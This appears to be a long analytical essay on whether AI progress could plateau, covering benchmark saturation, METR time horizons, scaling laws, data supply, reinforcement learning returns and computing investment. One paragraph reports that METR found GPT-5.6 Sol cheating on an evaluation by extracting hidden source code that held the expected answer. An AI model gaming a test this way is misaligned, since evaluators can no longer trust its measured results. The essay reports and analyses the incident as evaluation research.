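In the formula behind the ECI, scores level off as a test saturates, even if capability keeps rising steadily. If the slope α is 1, and capability C starts equal to the test's difficulty D and rises by one unit a year, the score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to about 1.

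The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, when the set launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Future models' scores on it will look flat even if the models keep getting better at mathematics.

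Errors in a test can make scores level off even earlier. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the problems, a perfect mathematician would score about 90%, and models would appear to stall there. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems.

METR has too few long tasks. Most of its original tasks took people 8 hours or less, as it acknowledged in February. To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data gave a reasonable lower limit but hardly any upper limit, which is why its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact. The November results make it less likely that it was only an artefact, because they include much longer tasks and the trend continued.

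Harder tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of designing them. If horizons keep doubling every four months, tasks of that length will stay useful for only a short time.

Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts, so a change in scoring rules could make progress look faster or slower.

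Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a benchmark can show which of two models is better, but that no scale of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer. One more point on a test may therefore reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. If he is right, we can't tell from any chart whether AI progress is accelerating. We could still detect a standstill, because new models would score no higher than old ones on a test that ranks models correctly and still has hard tasks left.

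### Objections to the time horizon

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, since unreliability is the main weakness of today's systems. METR's 80% horizons have generally risen at a similar rate to its 50% horizons, but the rates can differ over short periods. In the roughly three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original suite more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes, which would have looked like a stall on its own.

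Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software, and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the broader ECI. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, rather than to larger models. That would be evidence of a limit to scaling up models, rather than of a plateau in AI capability.

Other critics question METR's tasks and its figures for how long humans take to complete them. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks can all be scored automatically and never involve other agents. Few require care with a limited resource or carry heavy penalties for mistakes. METR itself lists these differences from real work. Witkin adds that the human times come from a very small sample, drawn largely from METR's professional circle. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a METR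 researcher has replied to critics of the method and maintains that the central findings hold.

Errors in the human times would change the trend only if they grew with task length. If people took twice as long as they should on every task, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same. If the times were instead accurate for one-minute tasks but four times too long for eight-hour tasks, two of the roughly nine doublings between those lengths would be spurious. A seven-month doubling time would become nine months, but growth would still be exponential.

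The criticism of the tasks is harder to answer, because any test that a program can score leaves out work without a clear measure of success. Kinniment and colleagues tried to include some of that work. According to Newsroom America, their models designed evaluations and graded philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

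### Benchmarks against real work

Naam estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work by converting ECI scores into 80% horizons on METR's scale and comparing them with horizons for tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave their AI systems. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Google's data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

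He also compares both companies with the best models available anywhere on 1 September 2026, for which his conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. The ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply real horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person would need. Fitting METR's formula to the two bands below, with midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives an estimate of the horizons that can serve as a rough check.

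| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The 80% horizons could be far off, because each curve rests on only two points and these horizons are much shorter than the tasks in the data. Still, between the last two rows, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's finding of slow growth therefore depends on the success rate he chose. At 50%, the doubling time is about five months, close to METR's trend, although the horizons themselves are much shorter than in METR's tests.

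Agents can improve on long tasks and remain unreliable on short ones if they fail at some kinds of work regardless of length. OpenAI's data fit that explanation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software to run and serve models. Because so much of the work has a low success rate, the average reaches 80% only on very short tasks.

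One of the three objections Naam considers to his comparison is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, and his estimate of 26.7 hours does look high. On METR's tests, the 80% horizon has been roughly four to eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon, so GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a work week suggests an 80% horizon of between 4 and 10 hours. That is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is in line with Naam's ratio of 33 but well below the 133 implied by 26.7 hours.

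Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratio of 133, which involves the best models from any company, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models only with each other.

Some of the tasks people give agents may also be impossible, because the idea does not work or the agent lacks access to something it needs. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be about 58% and 44%. The estimated 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes, which would shrink the gap by a factor of less than three.

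A larger part of the gap may arise because the two measures are based on different people's time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on its own coding issues. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own systems, a 12-minute task could take an outsider 1 to 3.5 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The 12-minute figure would still be the relevant one for companies deciding whether an agent can replace an experienced researcher.

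The choice of tasks can also distort the growth rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to keep back the tasks that agents usually fail. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same fixed sample of real tasks.

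## Could today's training methods run out of data or returns?

Both of today's main training methods give smaller gains as developers do more of them. Pre-training's diminishing returns follow a measured law, and its supply of text is finite. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs little new text, but it is becoming expensive. Capability has kept rising because developers increased their use of both methods exponentially while improving them.

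### What ten times more data buys

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of one) that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited data. The exponents a and b determine how fast these penalties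 shrink as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly, both because the published values were rounded and because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the data term by 10^(−0.3658), or 0.43, which removes 57% of the remaining penalty. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the formula's predictions for a model of that size trained on more data.

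| Training tokens | Data term | Total loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 | |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.931 | 0.043 |
| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 1.913 | 0.018 |
| 1,400 trillion | 0.006 | 1.905 | 0.008 |

The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by about 2% and the third by 0.4%. With the original unrounded constants, the first increase would have lowered the loss by 0.068, so the correction made extra data look less valuable.

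Developers do better by enlarging the model too. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so using ten times more parameters and tokens takes 100 times the compute, and it removes 56% of the loss above E. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget because the two exponents are nearly equal. The best ratio is about 20 to 1, and at that ratio each halving of the loss above E takes roughly 50 times more compute.

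The formula therefore describes returns that diminish steadily, with no sudden stop. But it is less reliable far from the data it is based on. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the reconstructed runs used at most 318 billion tokens, so the last row of the table assumes more than 4,000 times as many tokens as any of them.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall as small as 0.043 per token adds up to nearly 43 over a passage of 1,000 tokens, or about 800 words. The model then gives the actual passage a probability about 4 × 10^18 times as high as before.

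The improvement can also be concentrated in a few tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase. Suppose one token in 100 depends on something hard, like the result of a calculation, and the whole improvement comes from those tokens. The loss on each of them would fall by 4.3, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 72. A model that gave the right result a 1% chance would now give it a 72% chance. Users would see that the model had learned to calculate, even though its average loss had fallen by only 2%.

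Real improvements are more spread out than that, and the formula does not predict where they will occur. Dubach (2026) notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance on particular tasks. A small fall in loss might bring no improvement that users notice.

### When the public text runs out

The best-known estimate of the text supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They estimate that the indexed web, the part search engines cover, holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of it is good enough to train on, but developers can use that portion several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock is around 300 trillion tokens.

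The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach about 330 trillion tokens by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of text will be used up between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028.

Data runs out sooner if developers overtrain by using far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this deliberately, to get a small model that is cheap to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that fivefold overtraining would make data run out a year earlier.

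Finding more text would not delay a data shortage for long. Training datasets grow about 2.4-fold a year, so doubling the stock of text would add less than ten months. Including private messages and closed social media platforms could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would add only a year and a half, and it would gravely violate privacy. Paying people to write is no better, because ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

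All these dates depend on pre-training continuing to grow. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that this growth has stalled and that RL has been the new source of scaling since late 2024. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and using up the stock of text would take around 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If pre-training budgets grow slowly from here, the text could last well beyond 2028, but only because one source of progress had weakened.

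According to Constantin, the panel behind Stanford's AI100 report finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data for scaling. There may be plenty of text left, but little of the kind they want.

The loss formula also suggests that running out of text would be less abrupt than it sounds, because most of the gain from ordinary text would come before the supply ran out. At 300 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.011. Unlimited extra text of the same kind could lower the loss by no more than that, which is a quarter of the reduction from the first tenfold increase in Chinchilla's training data.

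### Substitutes for new text

Repeating text is the simplest substitute for new text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating data or adding computer code could each make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Training on the same data many times can make it worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues draw on this paper but assume a gain of no more than five times, because larger gains require very inefficient training. Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so repetition cannot push the date back further.

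More recent work is refining estimates of how quickly repeated text loses its value. *Practical Scaling Laws* uses a formula that separates the number of distinct tokens from the total number a model sees. The Chinchilla runs never repeated any text, so they can't be used to measure this loss.

Synthetic data, meaning text that models write, is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But its quality is a problem, because models trained repeatedly on model output can lose the rarer features of human writing and produce more uniform text. Mixing in human text reduces this problem.

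Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. If a model solves a type of mathematics problem in 10% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one correct solution in 30 attempts, and a developer can keep the correct solutions for training. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts for a similar chance. No program can reliably pick out the good attempts at an essay or a business plan.

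Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a technique that works well, distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's reasoning. Distillation makes existing ability cheaper, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the large one, and heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle.

Training environments are simulated workplaces or puzzles with automatic scoring, where a model can discover solutions that no person or teacher model wrote down. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

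Results from 2026 suggest that this kind of practice can replace a lot of text in some fields. In mathematics, where programs can check many answers, models came close to solving all of FrontierMath Tier 4 within 14 months of its launch. They did poorly when METR asked them to design AI evaluations, which requires judgment. Developers may therefore overcome the shortage of text in mathematics and coding long before they do in other fields.

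### How much reinforcement learning buys

Reinforcement learning (RL) also has diminishing returns. In pre-training, a model gets a correction at every token. In RL, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether the answer was right, so it learns less from each unit of compute.

Ord estimated the difference from a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's summary of his reading, 100 times more inference, meaning longer thinking on each problem, raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The percentages imply a figure closer to 4,300. Ord gets 10,000 by treating the RL slope as exactly half as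 steep as the inference slope.

Such poor returns were still a bargain at first, because RL was a tiny part of the training bill. Suppose it began at 1% of pre-training compute:

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Added cost of the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

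Ord estimates that each row gives about the same improvement, but the last one multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated that RL used about a tenth as much compute as pre-training, and that enough compute was available for another tenfold increase after RL caught up. He therefore expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thinks scaling will matter perhaps half as much as people had expected, which implies slower progress rather than a plateau.

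The steep trend up to November 2026 is a weak test of this forecast. Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026, and he warned that METR's time-horizon measurements might not show it because METR pays for as much inference as a model can use.

### Who pays for longer reasoning

Ord also argues that much of the apparent gain in models' intelligence comes from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and measured how far the earlier model fell below that line. That gap is the gain from RL at a fixed answer length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

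| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so they cost about 30 times as much. A company pays for longer reasoning at every use, whereas it pays for training only once, however many customers it has. The comparison covers two models from one company, and it cannot show how the shares change when developers improve an existing reasoning model.

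The cost of using AI agents can rise steeply as tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost for work that takes a person an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Ord suspects that the figures for OpenAI's models are several times too high, because METR was still estimating their prices.

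Epoch AI replies that these costs fall quickly once a model has reached a given level. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to fivefold in a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

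The reply is stronger on how long a new ability stays expensive than on how developers reach the next one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress at the top had required more expensive models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that scarce computing power will raise prices for the best models while cheaper ones catch up. A plateau could arise if the next ability became too expensive to develop or sell, even while current ones got cheaper.

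However, higher spending per task does not always mean worse value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger jobs take anyone more work. If an agent's task length and cost both double, it costs the same fraction of a human's wage as before, and developers could repeat the gain many times. Only gains that raise that fraction use up a limited budget. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was repeatable in this way, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord's GPT-5 figures show costs rising much faster than task length for one model near its limit, where both sides expect this. Comparing costs across successive models would settle the dispute.

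Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, partly because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis and the chart has few data points. In smaller experiments, a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope of improvement. RL can also teach models tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of thinking. Epoch AI adds that the amount of reasoning that models can do without writing out any steps also seems to be growing exponentially, apparently for reasons other than RL.

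### Abilities that scaling may not supply

Some critics argue that today's methods have a more basic limit than cost, because they leave out abilities that no amount of data or compute will add.

A new employee improves over months by absorbing feedback, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Patel sees a contradiction in the spending on training environments, because teaching models each skill in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves. If they won't, developers must keep training them in one skill after another, so he is "moderately bearish" in the short term.

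Reliability may be a consequence of the same gap. *Agent economics* assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task ten half-lives long succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Cutting the price per attempt tenfold would pay for an extra 3.3 half-lives at most, so cheaper inference does little to extend what agents can profitably do.

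METR's measurements suggest a gentler decline in success rates as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's formula gives a 12% success rate on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, or one success in about eight attempts. Repeated attempts would then be practical, at least where someone can recognise the successful one. But results on OpenAI's research tasks support the critics, since the estimated 80% horizon on those tasks barely changed in 2026 while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

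Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that a system trained mainly to predict text does not learn how physical objects behave, and that human-level AI needs a model of the world that it can use to plan. In *What game over for the latest paradigm*, Marcus raised the broader possibility that performance on some important tasks might not improve with scale. His example was a study of what people imply without saying it.

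Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who sat on the AI100 panel, questioned whether bigger is always better in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She later argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

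These examples weaken the case for large models more than the case for scaling. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. Its developers scaled up data instead of model size. To the extent that better methods also helped, the examples show progress continuing without larger models, which is a reason to doubt a plateau.

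The results of 2026 narrow the missing-abilities argument but do not refute it. Models made their large gains in mathematics and software without learning on the job as a person does. But those fields give quick feedback and require little knowledge of physical objects. Even within computer work, METR's estimated time horizons were far shorter for tasks that rely on vision than for software. A missing ability could therefore keep AI from reaching AGI even while scores in its strongest fields kept rising.

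### Would a new method arrive in time?

*Agent economics* mentions estimates that the breakthrough needed for learning on the job, if one is needed, will take 5 to 20 years, arriving between roughly 2031 and 2046. If every year in that range were equally likely, the chance of success before 2036 would be one in three. This is only an illustration, since nobody can reliably predict when a discovery will happen.

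A breakthrough may also be less necessary than it looks. Developers release new models every few months, and Villalobos and colleagues suggest that future training could use messages from users and the results of real-world experiments. Each new model could then learn from its predecessor's mistakes at work, though much more slowly than an employee does, and only if the companies using the models let developers train on their data. If scaling stopped being worthwhile, developers would also have a stronger reason to move researchers onto other methods, though these could take a long time to become practical, as neural networks did.

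Meanwhile, existing methods would keep getting cheaper. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* estimates that better algorithms and hardware would raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. At that rate, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in RL would take about six and a half years, and the equivalent 100-fold increase in inference a little over three. Those figures assume that RL improves as fast as AI training in general, which nobody has established. If it does, progress would slow but not stop during the years before a new method arrived.

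## How long can computing power and investment keep growing?

Spending on AI computing power cannot keep growing at its 2026 rate until 2036, because by then it would exceed the output of the world economy. Computing power could keep rising after spending levels off, since each year's chips do more computation for the same money. How fast it rises depends on electricity supply, chip factory capacity, construction times and investors' willingness to keep paying.

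### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates the main trends to the end of the decade. The table combines its figures with the spending plans of four large technology companies and an estimate for OpenAI from an Epoch AI essay on construction times.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest models | 4- to 5-fold |
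| Total capacity of the leading AI chips | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI's stock of computing power | 2.2-fold |
| Electricity demand of frontier AI | 2.1-fold |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 1.8-fold |

Training compute is growing about twice as fast as the stock of chips. This is possible only because the largest training runs started from a small share of that stock, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.5% while a run is under way. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and chip capacity 2.3-fold, the share would rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 19% in 2028 and 72% in 2030, and would pass 100% in 2031. Developers also need chips for customers and experiments, so they would reach the limit earlier. After that, training compute could grow only about as fast as the chip stock, which would be 2.3-fold a year unless chip production sped up.

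Epoch AI finds no single compelling reason for the trends to break before 2030. If they continue, the largest models that year would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on clusters of chips costing around $200 billion. The most likely causes of a break are a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of its own research, which would speed up progress.

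### Electricity

The world generates enough electricity for AI to keep growing through 2030. Epoch AI gives two estimates of AI data centres' share of global demand by then, 1.2% and 2% or more, and even the higher one is about as much as electric vehicles will use. Delivering enough power to a single developer is harder. If a developer needs one gigawatt in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its demand grows 2.1-fold a year, it would need 19 gigawatts in 2030.

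Data centres have grown fast enough so far. The largest AI supercomputer known to Epoch AI in 2025 was Colossus, which was built by Elon Musk's company xAI and needed about 300 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's successor to it, Colossus 2, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is a threefold increase in little more than a year.

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, the credit rating agency Moody's reported in November 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. A project that joined a ten-year queue now would get its power in 2036. Several American projects plan to generate their own electricity instead, but large power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build. Key4biz also interprets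 the American midterm elections as a vote for stricter regulation of data centres, which could lengthen the delays.

Developers can work around delays in connecting to the power grid by spreading a training run over several sites, and Epoch AI expects them to do so more often. Power shortages therefore look more likely to delay projects and raise their cost than to stop growth.

### Chips, memory and Taiwan

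Producing more chips requires more capacity in fabs, the factories that make them. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years. The manufacturing equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install it and reduce the number of faulty chips.

A single developer that wants $300 billion worth of computing power could need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. In 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for AI. Upgrading existing factories may not be enough to meet such demand, and a new advanced factory takes four to five years to build.

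AI processors need fast memory to supply their data, and this memory is already scarce. Moody's found that buyers had reserved almost all of the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. A company that wanted to double its order now would probably have to outbid competitors or wait until 2029.

Shortages also make spending a poor guide to the growth of computing power. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to increase capital expenditure by 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce previously forecast 50%. Higher component costs account for part of the increase, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). If prices rose by 15%, for example, 60% more money would buy only 39% more equipment.

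Dependence on Taiwan creates a different kind of risk, that supply could stop suddenly. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, most of them on the island. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most new deliveries within weeks, and Epoch AI estimates that a replacement fab would take four to five years. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Existing data centres would keep running, but the world would add very little capacity for several years, which makes this the most direct physical route to a plateau in computing power.

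### Why larger projects take longer

Longer construction times could slow growth even if no resource runs out. Epoch AI argues that investors will not commit trillions of dollars at once to something with uncertain returns. They will pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. The time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, which Epoch AI calls the lead time, therefore limits how quickly they can take these decisions. It rises with the size of the project:

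| Main constraint | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

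Lead time grows by about one year for each tenfold increase in investment, or four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

A delay of five years may look too long, since $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. The reason is that the delays accumulate. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one, so each such step adds about 0.34 years to the lead time, and every later step has to wait that much longer too. If the first step takes a year, the time needed for n steps is approximately:

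T = n + 0.17n²

Reaching $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps. The formula gives 5.3 years plus a 4.8-year delay, or just over ten years, which matches the published date of 2035.

The result is sensitive to the delay per tenfold increase. Epoch AI uses about a year in its main argument, but mentions eight months near the end of the essay and acknowledges that the true figure might be four months. With the same formula, an eight-month delay would move the trillion-dollar date to about 2034, and a four-month delay would move it to about 2032. Even with a full year's delay, computing power would still be growing by roughly 30% a year at the trillion-dollar date, so the argument implies a slowdown rather than a plateau.

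Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, governments could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. But Meta's Hyperion data centre has an expected lead time of four to five years.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and the memory shortage also fits the prediction of longer waits. But companies have not waited for returns before committing to the next expansion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. If investors are willing to fund each expansion before seeing returns on the last, lead times will slow growth less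 than Epoch AI expects, though losses will be larger if demand falls short.

The two Epoch AI analyses differ in tone but are compatible. *AI in 2030* is about whether the largest training runs can stay on trend, while the essay on lead times is about a developer's total computing power. Even as that total grows more slowly, a developer can keep training compute growing about fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips.

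### What the companies are spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. After the first quarter of 2026, the Financial Times calculated that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capex for the year, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. October's earnings reports barely changed the total. The table shows the companies' plans, compiled by Fitzgerald, and their free cash flow, which is the cash left after capex. The free cash flow figures come from the Financial Times, as relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

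| Company | 2026 capex, planned in January | 2026 capex, planned in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | about −$26 billion |

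In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft reduced its spending plan even though demand still exceeded supply, according to its finance chief, Amy Hood (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon and Google both expect to spend much more in 2027. SpaceX, which is not among the four, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua.

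Suppose the four companies kept increasing their spending by 77% a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, and the table uses an assumed growth rate of 5% a year in dollars, including inflation.

| Year | Capex of the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
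| 2034 | $70 trillion | 39% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | 112% |

Investment worldwide, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of world output. In 2032 the four companies would account for more than half of that investment, and in 2036 they would spend more than the world produces. Even if world output grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, their capital spending would reach 10% of it in 2032. Spending growth must therefore slow well before 2036, and probably by the early 2030s.

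Most professional forecasters expect this growth to slow much sooner. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* reports estimates from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the research firm Entext. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), an article on the end of the investment boom, reports figures from Morgan Stanley and Capital Economics.

| Forecaster | What it covers | 2027 | 2028 |
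|---|---|---|---|
| Entext | large data-centre companies | up about 25% | |
| Goldman Sachs | large data-centre companies | up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | |
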